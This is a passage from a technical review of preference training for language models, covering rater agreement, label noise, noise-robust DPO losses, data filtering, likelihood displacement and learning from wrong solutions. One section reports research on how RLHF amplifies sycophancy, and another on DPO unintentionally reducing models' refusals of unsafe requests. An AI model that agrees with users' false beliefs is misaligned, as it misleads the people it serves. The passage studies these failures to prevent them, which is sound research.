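Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can reveal how annotators differ but not a bias they all share, because the same votes would result if the favoured feature really made responses better. Their method, BA-DPO, therefore needs a person to name the suspect feature, and it then fits a bias parameter for that feature alongside the policy. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the planted test and, with real annotators on the MultiPref dataset, about half of the extra length that DPO had caused.

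### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. *TaP* (2025) measured this agreement on 300 general preference pairs, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) on persuasive arguments, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) on 400 pairs from dementia-care dialogues. Kappa in the table is agreement corrected for chance, so guessing would give 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

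| Study | Between people | Between a model judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Nearly 80% | Up to 90.3% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Kappa of 0.52 | 81.3%, with the majority |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 72.0%, with the majority |

A model judge can agree with the majority of human raters more often than two raters agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, but their majority is right on 90%. A fourth rater of the same quality would match that majority 74% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* includes a fairer test, which removes one person at a time and compares both that person's ratings and the judge's with those of the remaining people. In 84.1% of comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the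 excluded person did.

High agreement between models is harder to interpret because it could reflect accuracy or shared biases. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs. *MindTailor* (2026), on emotional-support replies, found 66% to 76% agreement between three model judges, or 82% to 91% excluding ties.

Ties account for much of the disagreement among people too. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. If a dataset doesn't allow ties, its labels for pairs that some annotators consider tied are close to random.

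People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent across similar prompts, so removing a few careless raters would not solve the problem.

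None of these figures measures systematic error. A bias that all raters share makes them agree more, so raters can have high agreement and still prefer the worse response on some prompts.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) started with labels they could treat as correct so that they could measure the damage from wrong ones. A 770-million-parameter T5 policy wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. They note that published estimates of label error mostly fall between 20% and 40%. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and then trained the policy with DPO.

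The experiments used three kinds of label noise. One flipped labels at random, another made errors more likely when the two gold rewards were close, and the third added random error to each reward before the two were compared. At the same error rate, all three were similarly harmful. When the error rate was below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% errors, and it did harm only when the labels were completely random.

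The formula for random flips may explain why the damage accelerates. As errors rise from 10% to 20%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which removes a quarter of the remaining signal. Between 35% and 45%, it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which removes two thirds. None of the three kinds of noise favours a particular feature, so the similarity between them doesn't show what would happen with raters who prefer longer answers.

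More recent experiments show a similar decline. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped up to 30% of the labels. At 30%, the DPO policy won only 34.5% of comparisons with one trained on the original labels. It had probably still improved on its starting point, since Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, ran a similar test with the same starting model and found that the SFT model won only 21.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO.

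### Two losses that allow for random flips

If a team knows roughly how many labels are wrong, it can build that into the loss. Label-smoothed DPO, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose an alternative, rDPO, which changes the sign of the second term and rescales the result. With $m$ for the DPO margin, the two losses are

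$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the true labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues call it unbiased. The pair from the start of this section has a true preference of 90%, a flip rate of 20% and a recorded preference of 74%. With many labels for that pair, a policy that minimises each loss would learn the following preferences.

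| Loss | Learned preference for A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |

cDPO shrinks a gap that the flips have already shrunk. Its advantage is caution, since at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it stops widening the margin of any single pair at 1.39, so one wrong label can do only limited harm. rDPO restores the true gap exactly, at the cost of more variable estimates. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its estimation error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ pairs and a policy with $d$ parameters. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, a known flip rate below one half and the same flip rate for every pair.

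A wrong guess of the flip rate can undo the benefit. If only 10% of labels flip, the recorded preference is 82%, and rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ corrects it to 103%. No finite margin then minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. Even with the right rate, rDPO keeps widening the margin of a pair that the policy already orders correctly. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a pair's weight in the update never falls below 0.33, whereas in DPO it falls towards zero. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a large model could easily overfit.

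Luo and colleagues gave both losses the true flip rate. The win rates are again measured against DPO trained on the original labels and averaged over three runs.

| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss at every rate, and cDPO did worse than plain DPO.

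Neither cDPO nor rDPO can correct a systematic error. In the length example, a shorter response that should have won 62% of comparisons won only 38%. cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would move this to 43%, which still favours the longer response. rDPO would move it to 30%, further from the correct 62%, because it strengthens whichever preference the labels already show.

Luo and colleagues found the same limit in simulations. They tied the label flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the learned direction and the true one. The average error was 0.591 for DPO, 0.592 for rDPO and 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. rDPO improved the estimate of the preferences' strength but not of their direction.

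### Correcting labels one pair at a time

Some newer methods try to find the individual wrong labels. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO checks each label against the policy's current margin for that pair. If the margin strongly favours the rejected response, the method shifts weight to the reversed label. If the margin is unremarkable, it treats the pair partly as a tie. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight, which stays at 1 unless the policy clearly favours the rejected response.

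In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, both methods won between 53.4% and 55.1% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original labels, at every rate of added flips. They may not have won because they found wrong labels, since they won 53.8% and 52.8% even with no added flips. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO was more accurate, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Some of the gain may come from errors already in UltraFeedback, and some from a general benefit of softening the labels.

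Small tests can also mislead. Cho and colleagues report that, on one set of 80 prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 66.9% with 5% of labels flipped to 71.3% with 20% flipped. The extra errors are unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size on 80 prompts mean little.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. Suppose we know the true reward gap $d$ between two responses, and that before we see the label, it is as likely to be flipped as correct. The lowest possible chance of misjudging whether a single label is flipped is then $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 10% for a gap of 2.2 and 27% for a gap of 1. Errors on pairs with small reward gaps are therefore mostly undetectable without more labels.

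The failure is worse when most labels share a bias, because the policy learns the bias first and the correct minority of labels then look like errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors.

### What filtering keeps and discards

A team can drop doubtful pairs instead of changing the loss. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose gold rewards implied a confidence in the better response at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 requires a reward gap of at least 1.39. This threshold consistently improved results under the two kinds of noise that depend on the rewards, even though it removed more than half the pairs. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance under every kind of noise.

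These results are optimistic because the filter used the gold reward, which nobody has in practice. A filter based on an ordinary reward model can miss the pairs that people find hard. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) shows that reward models predict similar reward gaps for pairs whether or not annotators agree on them. Even so, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports consistent improvements in public DPO datasets from a filter that uses prompt quality and removes pairs whose labels contradict a reward model's ranking.

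A strict margin can also change what kind of data remains. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required difference in ratings from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs whose chosen response came from a teacher model rose from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. A team that wants mostly on-policy data could lose some of it without noticing.

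Requiring several judges to agree is an alternative to requiring a margin. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three model judges to compare grammar corrections and kept only unanimous verdicts. Where people reached a consensus, unanimous verdicts matched it 77.4% of the time, while majority verdicts from split votes matched it 57.9% of the time. The check covered only 50 pairs of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

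Filtering can make a systematic bias worse. Suppose we keep only pairs with an apparent gap above 1.39, using the raters who add 1 to the reward of the longer response. A pair in which the longer response is truly better passes if its advantage is more than 0.39, but a shorter response needs an advantage of more than 2.39. The filter therefore discards many of the pairs from which the policy could have learned that a short answer can be better. Keeping only pairs on which all judges agree has the same effect when the judges share the bias.

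Repairing labels keeps more of the data, but the measured gains are small. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset by showing a language model similar labelled pairs and measuring how they changed the probability it gave to each label. A stronger model checked the flagged pairs and found 2.2 times as many errors as in random pairs. Reversing or removing the flagged training labels and then rerunning DPO improved ranking accuracy by only 0.5% to 0.6% on held-out pairs, and by 3.1% to 3.5% on test pairs with repaired labels.

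The same audit found errors in the test data. When the stronger model judged a test label to be wrong, trained models disagreed with that label 73% to 83% of the time, so correct answers can lower a policy's benchmark score.

### Are on-policy pairs harder to label?

Two responses from the same model tend to be similar, so the difference in quality can be small. Repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that pairs close in quality are harder to label. There is little direct evidence about same-model pairs. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had trained internal annotators and hired members of the public judge 209 pairs of responses, all written by Baichuan2-13B. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie. The test had no matching set of pairs from different models, so it can't show that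 same-model pairs are harder to label.

How a team pairs its samples matters at least as much. If the rewards of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random samples differ by 1.13 on average. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better response in a pair with that gap 76% of the time. If the team instead pairs responses whose rewards are two standard deviations above and below the mean, the gap is 4 and the rater is right 98% of the time.

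*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested this kind of selection with 200 samples per prompt. Pairing a sample scored two standard deviations above the mean with one scored two below gave the best results in most cases, and usually beat pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest. Pairs with small margins did poorly. This does not prove that better labels caused the gain, because the wider-margin pairs also have a larger quality delta. The judge's errors are likely to be largest at the most extreme scores, which may be why pairing the highest with the lowest did worse.

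A judge's published accuracy may not hold for on-policy pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually measure accuracy on responses from other models, whereas training applies the judge to the policy's own responses. A team can check the judge's accuracy by having people label a few hundred on-policy pairs, with ties allowed, and comparing the judge's labels with theirs.

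One advantage of on-policy pairs is that a judge's bias toward lists or bold text is less likely to determine the label, because responses from the same model tend to have similar formatting.

### When the data reward agreeing with the user

Agreeing with a user's false belief is a well-documented systematic error. Blank and colleagues found that the choice of teacher models can make a policy more sycophantic even when no rater is biased, but biased labels can also have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a preference for agreement passes from raters to the reward model and then to the policy.

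They consider prompts that contain a false belief and sort the responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only pairs with one response of each kind can teach the reward model to favour agreement in general. For these mixed pairs, they define the bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_{\mathrm{agree}} \succ y_{\mathrm{correct}} \mid x)}{P(y_{\mathrm{correct}} \succ y_{\mathrm{agree}} \mid x)}\right]$$

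If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average reward exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. When $B(x)$ is positive, light training against that reward therefore increases sycophancy.

The average can differ from a count of wins. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreement is obviously absurd. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. The reward model then scores correction higher on average, even though raters usually chose agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

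To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or an objection such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Biased raters may not be responsible in every case, because a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can also give the wrong answer a higher score.

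The measured difference predicted behaviour. When the team sampled several responses from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. An average over all prompts would have hidden the increase, since the reward favoured correction on most of them.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief:

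$$\lambda(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right)$$

The averages are over the starting model's responses. If all agreeing responses scored 0.3 higher than all correcting ones, the penalty would be 0.3. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. It keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level but does not reduce it further. The team did not train a policy with it.

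They also suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote a prompt labels the responses, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that repeats it. They did not test this, but a team could have each prompt's author and an unrelated rater label the same pairs for prompts with known errors, then compare how often each chooses the response that repeats the error.

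## Choosing a loss that can use bad responses

The loss determines what training does with the rejected response in each labelled pair. Some losses ignore it, while others lower its likelihood, which usually teaches the policy more but can also make the chosen response less likely.

### What each loss does with a rejected response

Imitation losses only raise the likelihood of good responses. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response in each pair, which Tajwar and colleagues call Pref-FT. Best-of-N and RWR are also imitation methods because they select or weight responses by reward but never give one a negative weight.

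DPO and IPO have an explicit negative gradient. Their first update raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO push down the probability of any sample that scores worse than expected. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a problem, and two are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The two upward pushes total 3.46, as do the six downward ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calls these totals the positive and negative gradient mass.

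| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | Pref-FT, offline best-of-N, offline RWR | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh samples | Online best-of-N, online RWR | PPO, REINFORCE, GRPO, on-policy DPO |

### DPO compared with imitation

Tajwar and colleagues compared the losses in the top row on the same data, using the toy problem and length tasks described earlier. In the toy problem with rare good responses, IPO found a better policy than best-of-N or RWR. They then added a term to the best-of-N loss that lowers the likelihood of the worse responses. This change alone closed most of the gap to IPO, which is good evidence that the negative gradient helps.

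The advantage was smaller when good responses were common. In a simpler version of that problem, with one-token responses, best-of-N even beat IPO.

In the length tasks, DPO likewise produced much shorter responses than Pref-FT when the best responses were rare (Min Length and Skew Length), and about the same result in Mode Length. DPO also raised the gold reward more than Pref-FT did on two ordinary preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Imitation is therefore a reasonable choice when the policy needs only a small change and the chosen responses are good. The reason to avoid it is stronger when the chosen responses are weak, because imitating them made the policies worse in the delta learning experiments.

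### On-policy DPO compared with offline DPO and PPO

Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs of fresh samples ranked by the reward model. In Min Length and Skew Length, this on-policy version learned much faster than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy RWR, and reached a better result overall. In Mode Length, all methods performed similarly.

In the toy problem, on-policy IPO beat both offline IPO, which lacks fresh samples, and on-policy RWR, which lacks a negative gradient, so each ingredient helped when added to the other. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fresh samples let the policy learn about a wider range of responses, while the contrastive loss extracts a stronger and less noisy signal from each batch. They did not prove that the signal is less noisy.

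They also warn that on-policy DPO will not always beat PPO. The comparison used small models and rewards for length, so it is a reason to try on-policy DPO but not to abandon PPO or GRPO.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering losses

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by comparing two measures of how far the policy is from the best policy. Forward KL averages over the best policy's responses, so it penalises the policy for missing any good one. This makes it mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalises bad ones. It is mode-seeking because the policy can lower it quickly by concentrating on a few good responses.

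Let $p_t$ be the policy after $t$ updates, $q$ the best policy and $\eta$ the learning rate. If every response has its own adjustable score, one update changes the log-probability of response $y$ by the following amounts, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y) - p_t(y)\big) \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p_t(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_t(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)\right]$$

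Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and a bad one, C. The table shows the result of three updates with $\eta = 1$.

| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| After three forward updates | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| After three reverse updates | 63% | 12% | 26% |
| Best policy | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The first forward update raises B most, because B is furthest below its target. The first reverse update raises A most, because the formula multiplies each change by the response's current probability. After three updates, the reverse version has lowered the bad response's probability further, but it has raised A past its target and left B too low.

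Both versions reach the best policy in this example after enough updates, but the difference matters because developers usually stop training early. One excellent answer may be enough for a chat assistant, but losing B does more harm in creative writing, or when a user samples many answers and picks one.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that offline imitation minimises the forward KL divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning and weighted imitation of fresh samples minimise a regularised reverse KL. Offline DPO and IPO don't exactly minimise either, but the probability they take from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses that are already most likely under the policy, which may or may not include the chosen response.

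### How the chosen response can become less likely

In the DPO example from the background section, final log-likelihoods of −52 and −60 give the same margin and loss as −48 and −56. But at −52, the chosen response, which started at −50, is only 14% as likely as before training, and the rejected one has become even less likely. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

A small update shows how this likelihood displacement happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one. DPO moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, so the log-likelihood of the chosen response changes in proportion to

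$$g_c \cdot (g_c - g_r) = \lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

Suppose $g_c$ has length 1 and $g_r$ has length 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the chosen response gains 0.4 and the rejected one loses 3.4. If the cosine is 0.8, the chosen response loses 0.6 and the rejected one loses 2.4. The margin grows in both cases, but when the gradients are closely aligned, lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one.

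The experiments by Tajwar and colleagues fit this account. DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained on AlpacaFarm, where one model wrote both. It raised the likelihood of the chosen responses for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, where different models often wrote the two responses. The policies also differed in size, so the contrast between responses may not be the only cause of the different results. In the toy problem, adding more prompts alone made the likelihood of the chosen responses fall instead of rise.

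The DPO loss also doesn't prevent probability from moving to responses outside the pair, as in the earlier example with three responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancelling out of the loss, and proposes keeping the total probability of the two compared responses roughly constant.

### Similar responses and lost refusals

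Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that displacement can occur even with a single prompt and one-word responses. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, briefly trained them to give the preferred answer, and then ran DPO on one prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. They call this catastrophic displacement. In benign displacement, the probability goes to equally good responses, as when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and "Yes" lost probability to variants such as "yes".

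The proposed explanation for the strange gain of "Yes" depends on the vectors that a model uses to turn its internal state into word probabilities. In a simplified example, each vector has one number for negation and one for emphasis: "No" is (1, 0.2), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The update moves the model's state along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (0, −0.8). The shared negation cancels out, so the state moves only towards less emphasis. This lowers the score of "No" by 0.16 and leaves "Yes" unchanged, so "Yes" gains on "No".

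For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). A hidden embedding is the vector that represents the text so far inside the model. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient formula with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

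To test the score, the team ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring pairs reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on low-scoring pairs increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the reduction.

In the most worrying result, training models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each training pair consisted of two responses sampled from the model itself, with a refusal always preferred to compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a small reward model ranked them. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

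Every label that compared a refusal with compliance favoured the refusal, so wrong labels can't explain the drop. The pairs were also on-policy, so sampling from the policy does not prevent this failure. Such sampling may even make the failure more likely, because a well-trained model often gives similar answers to the same prompt.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both tended to score high, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. A team that can classify its responses as refusals or compliant answers may therefore get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one of each.

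### When a falling likelihood is useful

Song and colleagues had already argued that a policy may need to make even the chosen responses less likely. If a dataset contains only mediocre responses, the best policy has to generate something else. In their 100-response simulation, both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the likelihood of the unseen best response, while the preferred training responses became less likely.

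Suppose that three explanations contain one, two and three useful steps, and each step adds 1 to the reward. The policy initially gives each explanation a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the policy learns that every extra step is worth 1, then with $\beta = 1$ it gives them final probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The chosen two-step explanation becomes less likely because the policy correctly generalizes that a third step would be better still. The same generalization would be harmful if the third step were padding, and comparing only the first two explanations can't distinguish these cases.

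A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is likely to be useful when those responses leave room for improvement and their difference from the rejected ones also leads the model to better unseen responses. The delta learning pairs often meet both conditions. A fall is dangerous when the chosen response is already what the developer wants, or when the two responses differ only in something unimportant. Two refusals of the same unsafe request meet both of these conditions, and almost any response that replaces a refusal will be worse.

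Neither the likelihood curve nor ranking accuracy can distinguish these cases, so a team has to sample from the policy to see which responses have replaced the chosen ones. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but almost every answer it wrote degenerated into repeating "textt", a token the original model hardly ever used.

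The runs collapsed because the model's internal state shifted in nearly the same way for good and bad responses. In the collapsed runs that were measured, this shift lowered the log-likelihood of both by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3 in an average list. The loss depends only on that difference, so it did little to stop the shift from growing.

Li and colleagues tested 17 families of base models, and 14 eventually collapsed. However, these runs used a loss that averages log-likelihood over tokens and has no reference model, as in SimPO, a variant of DPO. DPO at its usual settings also produced a shared shift, but no collapse, even with three times the standard amount of training. Li and colleagues consider likelihood displacement by itself routine and harmless, which is consistent with DPO having improved many chat models.

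### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy adds an imitation term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

In the worked example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra term is 4.8 when the chosen response has a log-likelihood of −48 and 5.2 when it has −52. The two outcomes have the same loss under DPO alone, but adding this term makes their losses different.

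DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It replaces the DPO margin with

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

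With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the policy values of −48 and −56 still give a margin of 1.0. The values of −52 and −60 give a margin of 0.1 × (−2 + 12 − 10) = 0, so the loss is the same as its starting value of 0.693.

Both remedies are suitable only when the chosen response is worth keeping. On pairs built from weak models, an imitation term pulls the policy towards responses no better than its own. Supervised fine-tuning damaged Geng and colleagues' policies in this way. DPO-Positive has a weaker pull, but it can still prevent a useful fall in the chosen response's probability. These terms therefore suit checked solutions, refusals and good human answers better than delta learning pairs.

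These changes to the loss also do not always work as well as better data. In the refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them further. DPO caused no displacement when trained on more varied responses, written by several other models and labelled by people. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an imitation term did not prevent the collapse, but removing the shared shift from the loss and penalising it separately prevented it in all four base models they tried, for up to three times the standard length of training.

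Researchers continue to propose other losses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance. *ACPO* (2026) constrains chosen and rejected responses differently in models that handle images and text. The chosen responses' log-ratios declined after about 1,000 updates under DPO, but they stayed steady under ACPO, where most of the change was in the rejected responses' log-ratios. Curves like these show that a method controls displacement, but a team still needs separate tests to tell whether the model's answers have improved.

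Razin and colleagues recommend an easier remedy, which is to make the responses in each pair more distinct. A team can do this by pairing responses from different models or by discarding pairs with high CHES scores. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding every pair that works poorly with a margin-based loss, since such pairs may still carry useful local information.

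### Learning from wrong solutions

Even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, a wrong solution may contain many correct steps. Lowering the likelihood of every step wastes information or does harm.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 7-billion-parameter models in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems with solutions. Training a model on its own correct solutions worked as well as training it on the stronger models' solutions to about twice as many problems. However, a solution can contain a wrong or irrelevant step and still reach the right answer, and imitation could reinforce such steps. As the number of self-generated solutions per problem grew, performance levelled off or got worse.

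Adding wrong solutions through ordinary DPO brought little improvement as the dataset grew. Setlur and colleagues got much better results by finding the point where each solution failed:

1. Sample a solution with a wrong final answer from the SFT model.
2. After each step, sample several ways of finishing the solution and count how many reach the right answer.
3. Find the first step after which the continuations usually fail, which they call the "first pit".
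4. Run DPO with a correct solution as the chosen response and the failed solution, cut off just after that step, as the rejected one.

For example, if 60% of continuations succeed after the second step and almost none after the third, the rejected response ends with the third step. Training then does not penalise the later steps, which may be correct arithmetic applied to a wrong number. Setlur and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by how much it changes the chance of success.

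The method performed about as well as imitation with eight times as much data. At the rates of improvement measured for imitation, eight times as much data lowers the error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Even a response with a wrong answer can be worth imitating if a strong model wrote it. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B only on R1 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. The fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model on AIME 2024 by 31.67%. Fine-tuning on correct traces did 5% to 10% better than fine-tuning on wrong ones. The wrong traces contained useful habits, such as checking earlier work and trying another approach.

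### Training only on mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, removed the positive signal. They sampled eight answers from the current policy for each problem in the MATH training set. One version of training used only the correct answers and raised their likelihood, while another used only the wrong answers and lowered their likelihood. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a problem at least once in the given number of tries.

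| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

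Training only on mistakes came within a point of PPO on MATH with one try and preserved the model's ability to find a solution in many tries, whereas training only on correct answers reduced that ability. AIME has 30 problems, so the lead over GRPO at 256 tries is one problem. The combination in the last row, which Zhu and colleagues call Weighted-REINFORCE, gave the best overall balance.

These results are consistent with the claim that negative gradients are mode-seeking, even though mode-seeking training should reduce variety, because the effect on variety depends on which responses the loss pushes down. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, penalising a token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. One update of size 1 has the following effects on three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

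| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After penalising the first | 50% | 38% | 11% |
| After penalising the third | 61.4% | 29.8% | 8.8% |

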